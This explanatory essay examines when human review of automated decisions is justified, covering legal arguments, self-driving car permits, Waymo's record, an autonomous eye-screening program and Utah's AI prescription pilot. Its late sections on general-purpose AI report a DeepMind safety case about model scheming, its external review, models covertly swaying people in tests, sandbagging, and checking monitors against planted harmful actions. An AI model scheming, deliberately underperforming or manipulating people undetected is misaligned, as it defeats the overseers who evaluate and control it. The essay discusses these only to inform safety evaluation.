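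Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand* that reviewing a machine's reasons isn't enough when the law requires an official to give reasons. US agencies, for example, must explain new regulations in writing. She thinks officials work out what they believe partly by writing it down, and that someone who edits a finished draft accepts its framing too easily. She criticises a plan by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, to delete half of all federal regulations with 7% of the usual human work. Under the plan, lawyers would have spent 30 minutes on each rule.

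Half an hour is plainly too little, but the general argument is less certain. Senior officials already sign explanations that their staff wrote. Dooling accepts this because the staff are part of the agency, but she treats an AI system as an outsider, like a contractor or lobbyist. A critic could reply that a careful official can reject a bad argument in a draft, whoever or whatever produced it.

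The argument from dignity is that a machine treats a person as an object when it decides something important about them from their data. In its strong form, the argument is that a human decision is more respectful simply because a human makes it. A weaker form is that human decision-makers matter because they can consider someone's circumstances and hear objections. The weaker form is easier to defend, because a clerk who can only answer "that's all the computer will let me do" doesn't show the claimant much respect, despite being human. Dignity also matters less for some decisions than others, such as whether to shoot down an incoming missile, which Crootof and colleagues point out has no claim to a human decision.

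These are good reasons to involve a person, but they don't excuse missing evidence. A caseworker can't judge an objection to a fraud score without knowing how often such scores are wrong. An office that respects its claimants should make a reasonable effort to find out whether its accusations are usually true.

### Should judges be people who could be judged?

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judgment on grounds other than accuracy. They argue that people who judge others should be *role-reversible*, meaning they could face the same kind of judgment. A juror in a criminal trial, for example, could one day be the defendant. When jurors judge with that in mind, citizens are in a sense governing themselves. An AI system can't take part in this way, however accurate it is, because it can't stand trial or go to prison.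 They suggest that the law will be ready for robot judges when robots also stand trial as defendants.

In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez call this a "deontic" reason, one based on duty rather than results. They add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier. They consider mercy essential to a humane legal system and think it impossible to automate, even in principle.

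Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is valuable for the ends it serves, and that a system with AI judges might achieve those ends another way. For example, if the aim is to stop judges from imposing punishments they would never accept for themselves, a legislature could limit the punishments an AI judge may impose. On this view, democracy needs role-reversibility while people are the judges but might not need it once AI judges replace them. This reply will not satisfy someone who thinks that being judged by a fellow citizen matters in itself.

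Even if Brennan-Marquez and Henderson are right, their argument gives the benefits office little support. It is strongest for criminal trials, and it requires a person to judge the case rather than approve a machine's result. Many officials are also unlikely ever to be subject to the kind of decisions they make. A caseworker with a secure salary, for example, may never need to claim benefits. Anyone who might need to claim them one day has a good reason to ask how often the score is wrong.

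### The case for removing the reviewer

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues that the law should sometimes require automation instead of human review. Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, reasons roughly as follows:

1. For some high-stakes decisions, AI is more accurate, safer or more consistent than people.
2. If the law requires a person to approve or override those decisions, it brings back mistakes that automation would have avoided.
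3. The law should compare how people and machines perform and favour whichever does better.
4. It should therefore stop requiring human review where AI does better, and should sometimes require automation or forbid people to intervene.

Lobel mainly objects that lawmakers hold people and machines to different standards. They count a machine's failures but seldom ask how often people fail at the same task. She wants them to compare people and machines on six points: how well they perform, how available they are to those who need them, how easy they are to explain, how easily someone can trace their failures, how well they improve, and who is liable for them. People don't necessarily do better on explanation, since they often can't say accurately why they made a decision.

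In one of Lobel's examples, planes may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments meet accuracy requirements and the autopilot is flying. In another, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2023 that would have required a human safety driver in self-driving trucks. Lobel supported the veto because she thought a driver's override might make the trucks less safe. The bill's supporters also wanted to protect truckers' jobs, which she treats as a separate question. Crootof and colleagues similarly want policymakers to say so openly when they keep a person in place to save a job.

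The aviation example is persuasive because the rule sets accuracy requirements and doesn't rely on pilots to make up for poor instruments. Some of Lobel's other evidence doesn't support removing people. She cites a study by Amit Haim in which algorithmic tools helped child-welfare caseworkers make better decisions, but that is a reason to give caseworkers the tools, not to replace them. She also says criminal-justice tools such as COMPAS reduce racial bias overall, but Green cites studies in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Lobel could argue that this bias came from the judges and not the score, but that wouldn't prove the score is fair.

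Lobel's rule requires as much evidence as Green's. Claiming that AI outperforms people means comparing two error rates, so an office that has measured neither can't use her argument to remove its caseworkers. Her view of fear and trust is also open to dispute. In experiments, some patients gave up better care to have a human make the decision. Lobel considers this irrational, but a patient who values being heard might knowingly accept a somewhat higher risk of error.

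### Can review buy time?

A more modest defence of review is that it lets an organisation try a promising system while it collects evidence. Laboratory tests can't fully reproduce the people, records and staff involved when a system is in use. Waiting can also harm people, such as patients whose disease a new program would have found. In the meantime, a reviewer might limit the harm from the system's errors. Crootof and colleagues note that people often check an algorithm's results in the early stages of its development and use.

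Using the system doesn't automatically produce evidence, because the benefits office's records show only what its caseworkers decided. To run a real trial, the office would have to set an end date and an acceptable error rate in advance, and have investigators independently check a random sample of decisions. If they checked ten decisions a week, they would need about 30 weeks to reach the roughly 300 decisions, all without errors, that support an error limit of 1 in 100.

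Human review works best as an excuse for missing evidence when mistakes are easy to reverse. No one can undo a wrongful arrest or a missed tumour, whereas a benefits office can pay a missed benefit late, although the claimant may by then have fallen behind on rent.

The office could often avoid relying on an untested reviewer. It could calculate scores without showing them to anyone, let caseworkers handle claims as before, and compare the scores with what investigators find. Claimants would face no new risk from the score. The comparison wouldn't show how caseworkers behave once they see the scores, so the office might then need a small trial with staff.

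At best, then, the argument justifies temporary permission to use a system. But Article 22 of the GDPR and the Cures Act exemption for medical software continue to apply to a reviewed system even if no one ever produces the missing evidence.

### Humanwashing

In 2026 Wilson and colleagues gave the name *humanwashing* to the practice of using human involvement to make a system sound safer than anyone has shown it to be. The name is based on "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is.

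They mainly criticize the phrase "human in the loop", which can suggest that a person controls a system when they only receive its output. When someone operates a robot remotely, there is a real loop, because the robot's sensors send information to the operator and the operator sends instructions back. A typical decision system has no such return path. It produces a score, someone accepts or rejects it, and the process ends. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means only keeping them informed.

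Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what the person is doing. People who give feedback while a system is learning can be part of a loop, but that process isn't designed to provide oversight. If the person takes part in actual decisions, the next question is what effect they have and whether anyone has evidence of it. If they have no evident effect, the claim is probably humanwashing.

This test is useful because it puts the burden of proof on whoever cites the human as a safeguard. The word itself is harsher than the test justifies, since evidence may be missing only because nobody has looked. "Unproven" would then be fairer. The paper is a critique of language and doesn't measure how often companies mislead people. Dropping the word "loop" wouldn't solve the problem, because "a caseworker makes every decision" can be just as misleading.

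### Reviewers who no longer do the task

A reviewer who passes a test may still get worse at the job. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (July 2026) argues that people need practice to keep the skills that oversight requires, and that AI takes over the work that gives them this practice. A lawyer who spends two years checking AI-drafted contracts might no longer notice a strategic omission. As the system improves, the organisation gives it more of the work, and the reviewers become less able to tell when it is wrong.

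Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators in 1983, but the article adds little direct evidence for it. AI models went from 39% to about 94% on a set of doctoral-level science questions, on which human experts score about 65%, but this doesn't show that the experts got worse. Reviewers might also get better at checking with practice, even as they get worse at doing the task themselves. How much skill they lose probably depends on how much of the original task they still do. A caseworker who investigates every flagged claim from scratch gets far more practice than one who only approves scores.

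But if reviewers do lose skill, testing them once isn't enough. Ten years after the benefits office introduces its score, many of its caseworkers will never have judged claims without one, so the original test results will be poor evidence of their skill. This also complicates the idea of using review as a temporary measure, because reviewers may be at their best during the trial and decline once the system becomes permanent.

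The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without AI, much as pilots must sometimes fly without autopilot. It also recommends that the law require proof that reviewers can override a system, not just that a reviewer exists. Practicing without AI would take up some of the time that the system saves the office.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term *calibration debt* for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance the evidence justifies. Months of good results can widen the gap by building trust, and serious failures may be too rare to close it. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people who make high-stakes decisions with AI justify them in their own words. Their paper proposes a framework but reports no new measurements, so it doesn't show how common the problem is or whether written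 justifications would help.

### The premise that divides them

Green and Lobel reach nearly opposite conclusions about automation, but both want to know how people and machines perform, and neither accepts an untested reviewer as a reason to trust a system. People who defend human judgment for the sake of dignity or self-government have no reason to object to measuring how well it works. Only those who defend review as a way to gain time accept missing evidence, and they accept it only temporarily.

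Lobel, Green, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson disagree about whether people are owed whichever decision process makes the fewest mistakes. Suppose careful tests show that a program gets 2% of cases wrong by itself and 4% wrong when a person can overrule it. Over 10,000 cases, the person's involvement adds 200 wrong decisions. Lobel would have a strong case for removing the person. Green would agree only if the decision needed little discretion. In a criminal trial, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would keep a human judge and accept the extra mistakes. More testing could make the figure of 200 more precise, but it couldn't settle whether a human judgment is worth that many errors.

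## When has evidence been allowed to replace the reviewer?

Regulators have let evidence replace a human check mainly where a system does one task under stated conditions, so its failures can be counted. California allows cars to drive with nobody at the wheel after staged testing, and the FDA has authorised a program that detects an eye disease without a doctor reading the images. The two regulators required very different proof. General-purpose AI is a harder case because nobody can list all its tasks in advance.

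### Which cars need a permit

California may require a permit for one self-driving car but not for another that steers and brakes in much the same way, depending on whether a person is supposed to be watching the road. Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises, as with Tesla's Autopilot in the Key Largo crash. At Level 3, the system monitors the road, but a person must take over when prompted. Levels 4 and 5 need no driver, although a Level 4 car can drive itself only under certain conditions.

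The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* applies only to Levels 3 to 5. A manufacturer can therefore sell a Level 2 system without the test miles and safety evidence that the permit rules require. Ordinary vehicle safety law still applies, but the driver's supervision takes the place of the permit.

A company can't avoid the rules by putting a person in a car it designed to drive itself. The definition covers cars designed "with the goal" of reaching Level 3 or above, even when a test driver is present. The EU similarly classifies a high-risk system by its purpose, regardless of who reviews the output.

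### Removing the driver in stages

California revised its permit rules in April 2026. As the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains, a manufacturer goes through three stages:

1. It tests the car for at least 50,000 miles with a trained driver who can take over at any moment.
2. It tests the car for another 50,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat.
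3. It applies to deploy the car commercially.

Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, an application for a driverless car lists the car's collisions, its hard braking and the times it got stuck in traffic. The manufacturer must also submit a description of its *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The department may ask outside experts to help review it. For heavy trucks, each testing stage takes 500,000 miles.

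Meeting the mileage requirement does little by itself to show that a car is safe. In the cities where the driverless taxi company Waymo operates, human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A driverless car with the same crash rate would have an 83% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and one with five times that rate would still have a 39% chance. The requirements for mileage, data and the safety case set no maximum crash rate, so officials have to judge whether the evidence as a whole is good enough.

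Remote assistants can still help a driverless car when it meets a situation it can't handle, such as a blocked street, and the safety case must state how long messages between the car and the assistant take. But the assistants are not there to stop a crash half a second away.

### Why 275 million miles?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died on the roads, a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

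The calculation is the same as for a run of error-free test cases, with miles in place of cases. A fleet whose death rate matched that of human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving about 275 million miles without a death, so a fleet that did so would have shown, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher than theirs. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

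A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety before sale by test driving alone, and called for new test methods and rules that adapt as evidence arrives.

If regulators wait for proof that driverless cars are safe, people may die in crashes that better cars would have avoided, but allowing the cars on the road sooner makes the public part of the test. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that cars put on the road too early could provoke a backlash that stops the industry.

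### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with people driving the same distance in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone (roughly 180 instead of 1,020) and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58).

This is strong evidence of fewer injuries on city streets, and far more evidence than anyone has published for most of the human-reviewed systems discussed earlier. Waymo designed the comparison, but it counts crashes that other drivers caused, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the analysis.

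The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it doesn't establish the fatality rate, because their figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the death still belongs in the comparison because the human death rate also includes crashes in which one of the drivers was blameless. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it covers rural roads and freeways as well as the streets where Waymo mostly drives.

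Waymo itself says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths. At the national rate, there would be about three deaths on average in 271 million miles. A fleet twice as safe would have one or two, and chance could easily hide the difference.

Injury crashes happen often enough to measure, but they are only indirect evidence about deaths. If Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes but each was 5.6 times as likely to kill someone, the number of deaths would be the same. The 95% fall in serious crashes makes that unlikely, since it suggests that the remaining crashes are milder than usual, but it doesn't rule out a rare fault that kills people at high speed. Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.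 Those results depend on how realistic the simulation was.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman, 2025) also warns that each software update may make earlier miles a poor guide to the current car. Waymo pools its miles across software versions because separating them would make the results less certain. It uses its safety case, not its crash record, to decide whether a new version is ready. Anyone who wants to know whether the latest update is safe therefore has to trust evidence that is less public than the crash data.

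### When the driver had to come back

In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, which the company's comparison with human drivers leaves out. On 5 November, three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV imposed the ban on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo replied that the incident on Highway 101 involved no collisions or injuries.

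The department could act before anyone was injured, because its rules define an imminent hazard as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation can finish. Waymo cars had already driven into closed freeway work zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area in 13 earlier cases, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Waymo had paused freeway rides in May, recalled its software and later resumed the service.

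California's freeway ban puts the burden of proof back on Waymo. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it allows them back. Meanwhile, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. It still carries passengers without a driver on city streets, where its record is strong.

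### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. IDx-DR, a program now sold as LumineticsCore, checks photographs taken at an ordinary clinic for this damage. Its result is an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in 12 months, and no doctor has to interpret the photographs first.

Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, and his colleagues published the program's *pivotal trial* (the main study supporting its authorisation) in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known retinal disease at ten primary care sites in the United States. Clinic staff photographed the participants' eyes after standard training. Specialists at an independent centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and the researchers used those grades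 as the correct answers when checking the program's.

The researchers had set targets in advance for the program to detect at least 85% of people with more than mild disease (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clear at least 82.5% of the others (its *specificity*). It achieved 87.2% and 90.7%, and could analyse the photographs of 96.1% of participants. Only 198 participants had more than mild disease, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was wide, from 81.8% to 91.2%, and the true figure could have been below the target.

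In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device it allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. Its trial had shown that the program was reliable when used by the kind of staff who would operate it.

Suppose clinics test 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. At the trial's rates, the program refers 84 healthy people, and a specialist soon finds nothing wrong with them. It also misses 13 who are ill, and they may go a year before anyone examines their eyes again. The program therefore removes the human check mainly for patients it clears, so its sensitivity matters most to them. But many people with diabetes never get the recommended eye examination, and without the program they may not be tested at all.

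The developer has accepted liability for the program's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous medical AI should do this. Doctors remain responsible for using the program on suitable patients and following up its results. The cost of a wrong diagnosis therefore falls on the company, which holds the test data and can improve the program, rather than on a clinic that never interprets the photographs and could hardly have caught the mistake.

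### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has an office that can relax certain rules for companies that test AI under an agreement with it. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The system asks patients about their health and medicines, then renews the prescription or passes the request to a doctor. The pilot began with about 190 common drugs and excluded painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections.

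Under the plan, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the AI can renew prescriptions in that class by itself. The doctors' review is a temporary way of collecting evidence, much like the test driver's miles in California.

If doctors find no errors in the 250 renewals they review, Utah can be 95% confident that the AI's error rate in that class is below about 1.2%. That could still mean about 1,200 mistakes in 100,000 renewals. The calculation assumes that doctors notice every bad renewal. If they notice only half, the limit rises to about 2.4%.

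A doctor who merely clicks "approve" produces almost no evidence. For the review to work as a test, the pilot would have to record:

- the doctor's own decision, made before seeing the AI's answer in at least a sample of cases;
- every disagreement, and which decision a second doctor thought was right;
- the requests that the AI refused or passed on, since a system that handles only easy cases will look accurate;
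- the drug, the dose, the patient's relevant conditions and the software version;
- what happened to the patient afterwards, including side effects and missed doses.

Utah would also need to decide beforehand how many errors would keep the AI under review. Counting to 250 cases doesn't distinguish an AI that makes ten serious mistakes from one that makes none. A good result for a whole drug class could also mislead if 240 of the 250 renewals were for the same drug.

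Doctronic had reported that its AI's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That was a different task, and agreement with a doctor doesn't prove that either plan was right.

### Systems without a fixed task

A driverless car only drives and IDx-DR looks for only one disease, but a general-purpose AI system in the fictional benefits office might summarise a medical report, draft a refusal letter and change a payment record on the same day. Its error rate on summaries is a poor guide to its error rate on payments, and staff may think of new uses every week. If the system acts as an agent, it may also take steps that nobody specified, and people approve nearly all the steps that agents propose.

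Developers have turned to safety cases partly for this reason. A safety case starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular setting, such as "this assistant can't send money to the wrong person". It breaks the claim into smaller ones and links each to evidence. Reviewers look for *defeaters*, or reasons a step might fail. For example, the assistant might be unable to make payments but able to edit the details of the account being paid.

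Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It concerned *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and understood its own situation. It cited tests to show that the model lacked these abilities.

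In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found that DeepMind's argument relied on human oversight without enough justification. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so a supervised AI would need the same skill to do such harm. The reviewers objected that the safety case did not specify who would check the AI's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut the AI down.

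They also disputed the claim about employees. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Ordinary checks failed to stop either fault, even though nobody was hiding it. AI systems can also work faster than employees and produce more than people can read, and many copies of one model can make the same mistake. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

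The review doesn't show that Gemini was dangerous. DeepMind had itself listed several of these weaknesses, and the reviewers could not tell whether it had used the safety case to approve the model or meant it as research. They judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, which required evidence of how well DeepMind's own reviewers and automated monitors performed under realistic pressure, in effect their catch rate.

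### Evidence in place of one error rate

An organisation can gather evidence for each use it allows, even though no single figure could show that a general-purpose system is reliable at everything. The benefits office could measure the assistant's errors on summaries and letters separately, and let it work unreviewed only on tasks where its error rate is low enough. The assistant would then be approved for each task on evidence from that task, much as IDx-DR was approved for a specific use.

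For everything else, the office could limit the damage the assistant can do. If the assistant has no access to payment records, its error rate on payments matters much less. The office would then have to test that restriction, for example by having specialists try to get the assistant to bypass it. If an automated monitor is supposed to stop harmful actions, testers can plant some and count how many it blocks.

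A developer may also try to show that a model is incapable of a particular harm. This is difficult because the model might fail a test for reasons that won't apply in use, or it might do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Barrett and colleagues also found that nine of DeepMind's 11 tests of situational awareness checked the same thing, which was whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task.

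For the most serious harms, testing alone can't provide enough evidence. Safety engineers often aim for a failure probability of about one in a billion, which would take around 3 billion failure-free trials to demonstrate. Barrett and colleagues therefore want developers to add other kinds of evidence, including a log of known hazards, strict control of updates and independent assessment. They also say that the rigour should match the possible harm, so a benefits office doesn't need all of this to let an assistant draft letters.

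### Monitoring after the reviewer has gone

Removing the reviewer also removes the information their corrections provided, so an organisation has to replace it deliberately. Utah could send a random sample of its AI renewals to doctors who decide each case without seeing the AI's answer. Clinics that use IDx-DR could send some patients with negative results to a specialist, because missed disease would otherwise stay hidden longest.

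Random samples usually miss very rare failures, so the organisation also needs reports of accidents and near misses. California requires driverless car companies to report system failures, stranded cars and hard braking as well as collisions. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must respond within 72 hours, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

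Someone must also decide in advance what would end the permission. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case name the changes that would make it invalid, such as a new model version, a wider use or a jump in ability. Under a similar rule in California, a company that wants to make certain changes to the approved operating conditions of its driverless cars must update its safety case and usually drive at least 25,000 more test miles.

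All this depends on honest records. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco, where Cruise was then Waymo's main rival, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging.
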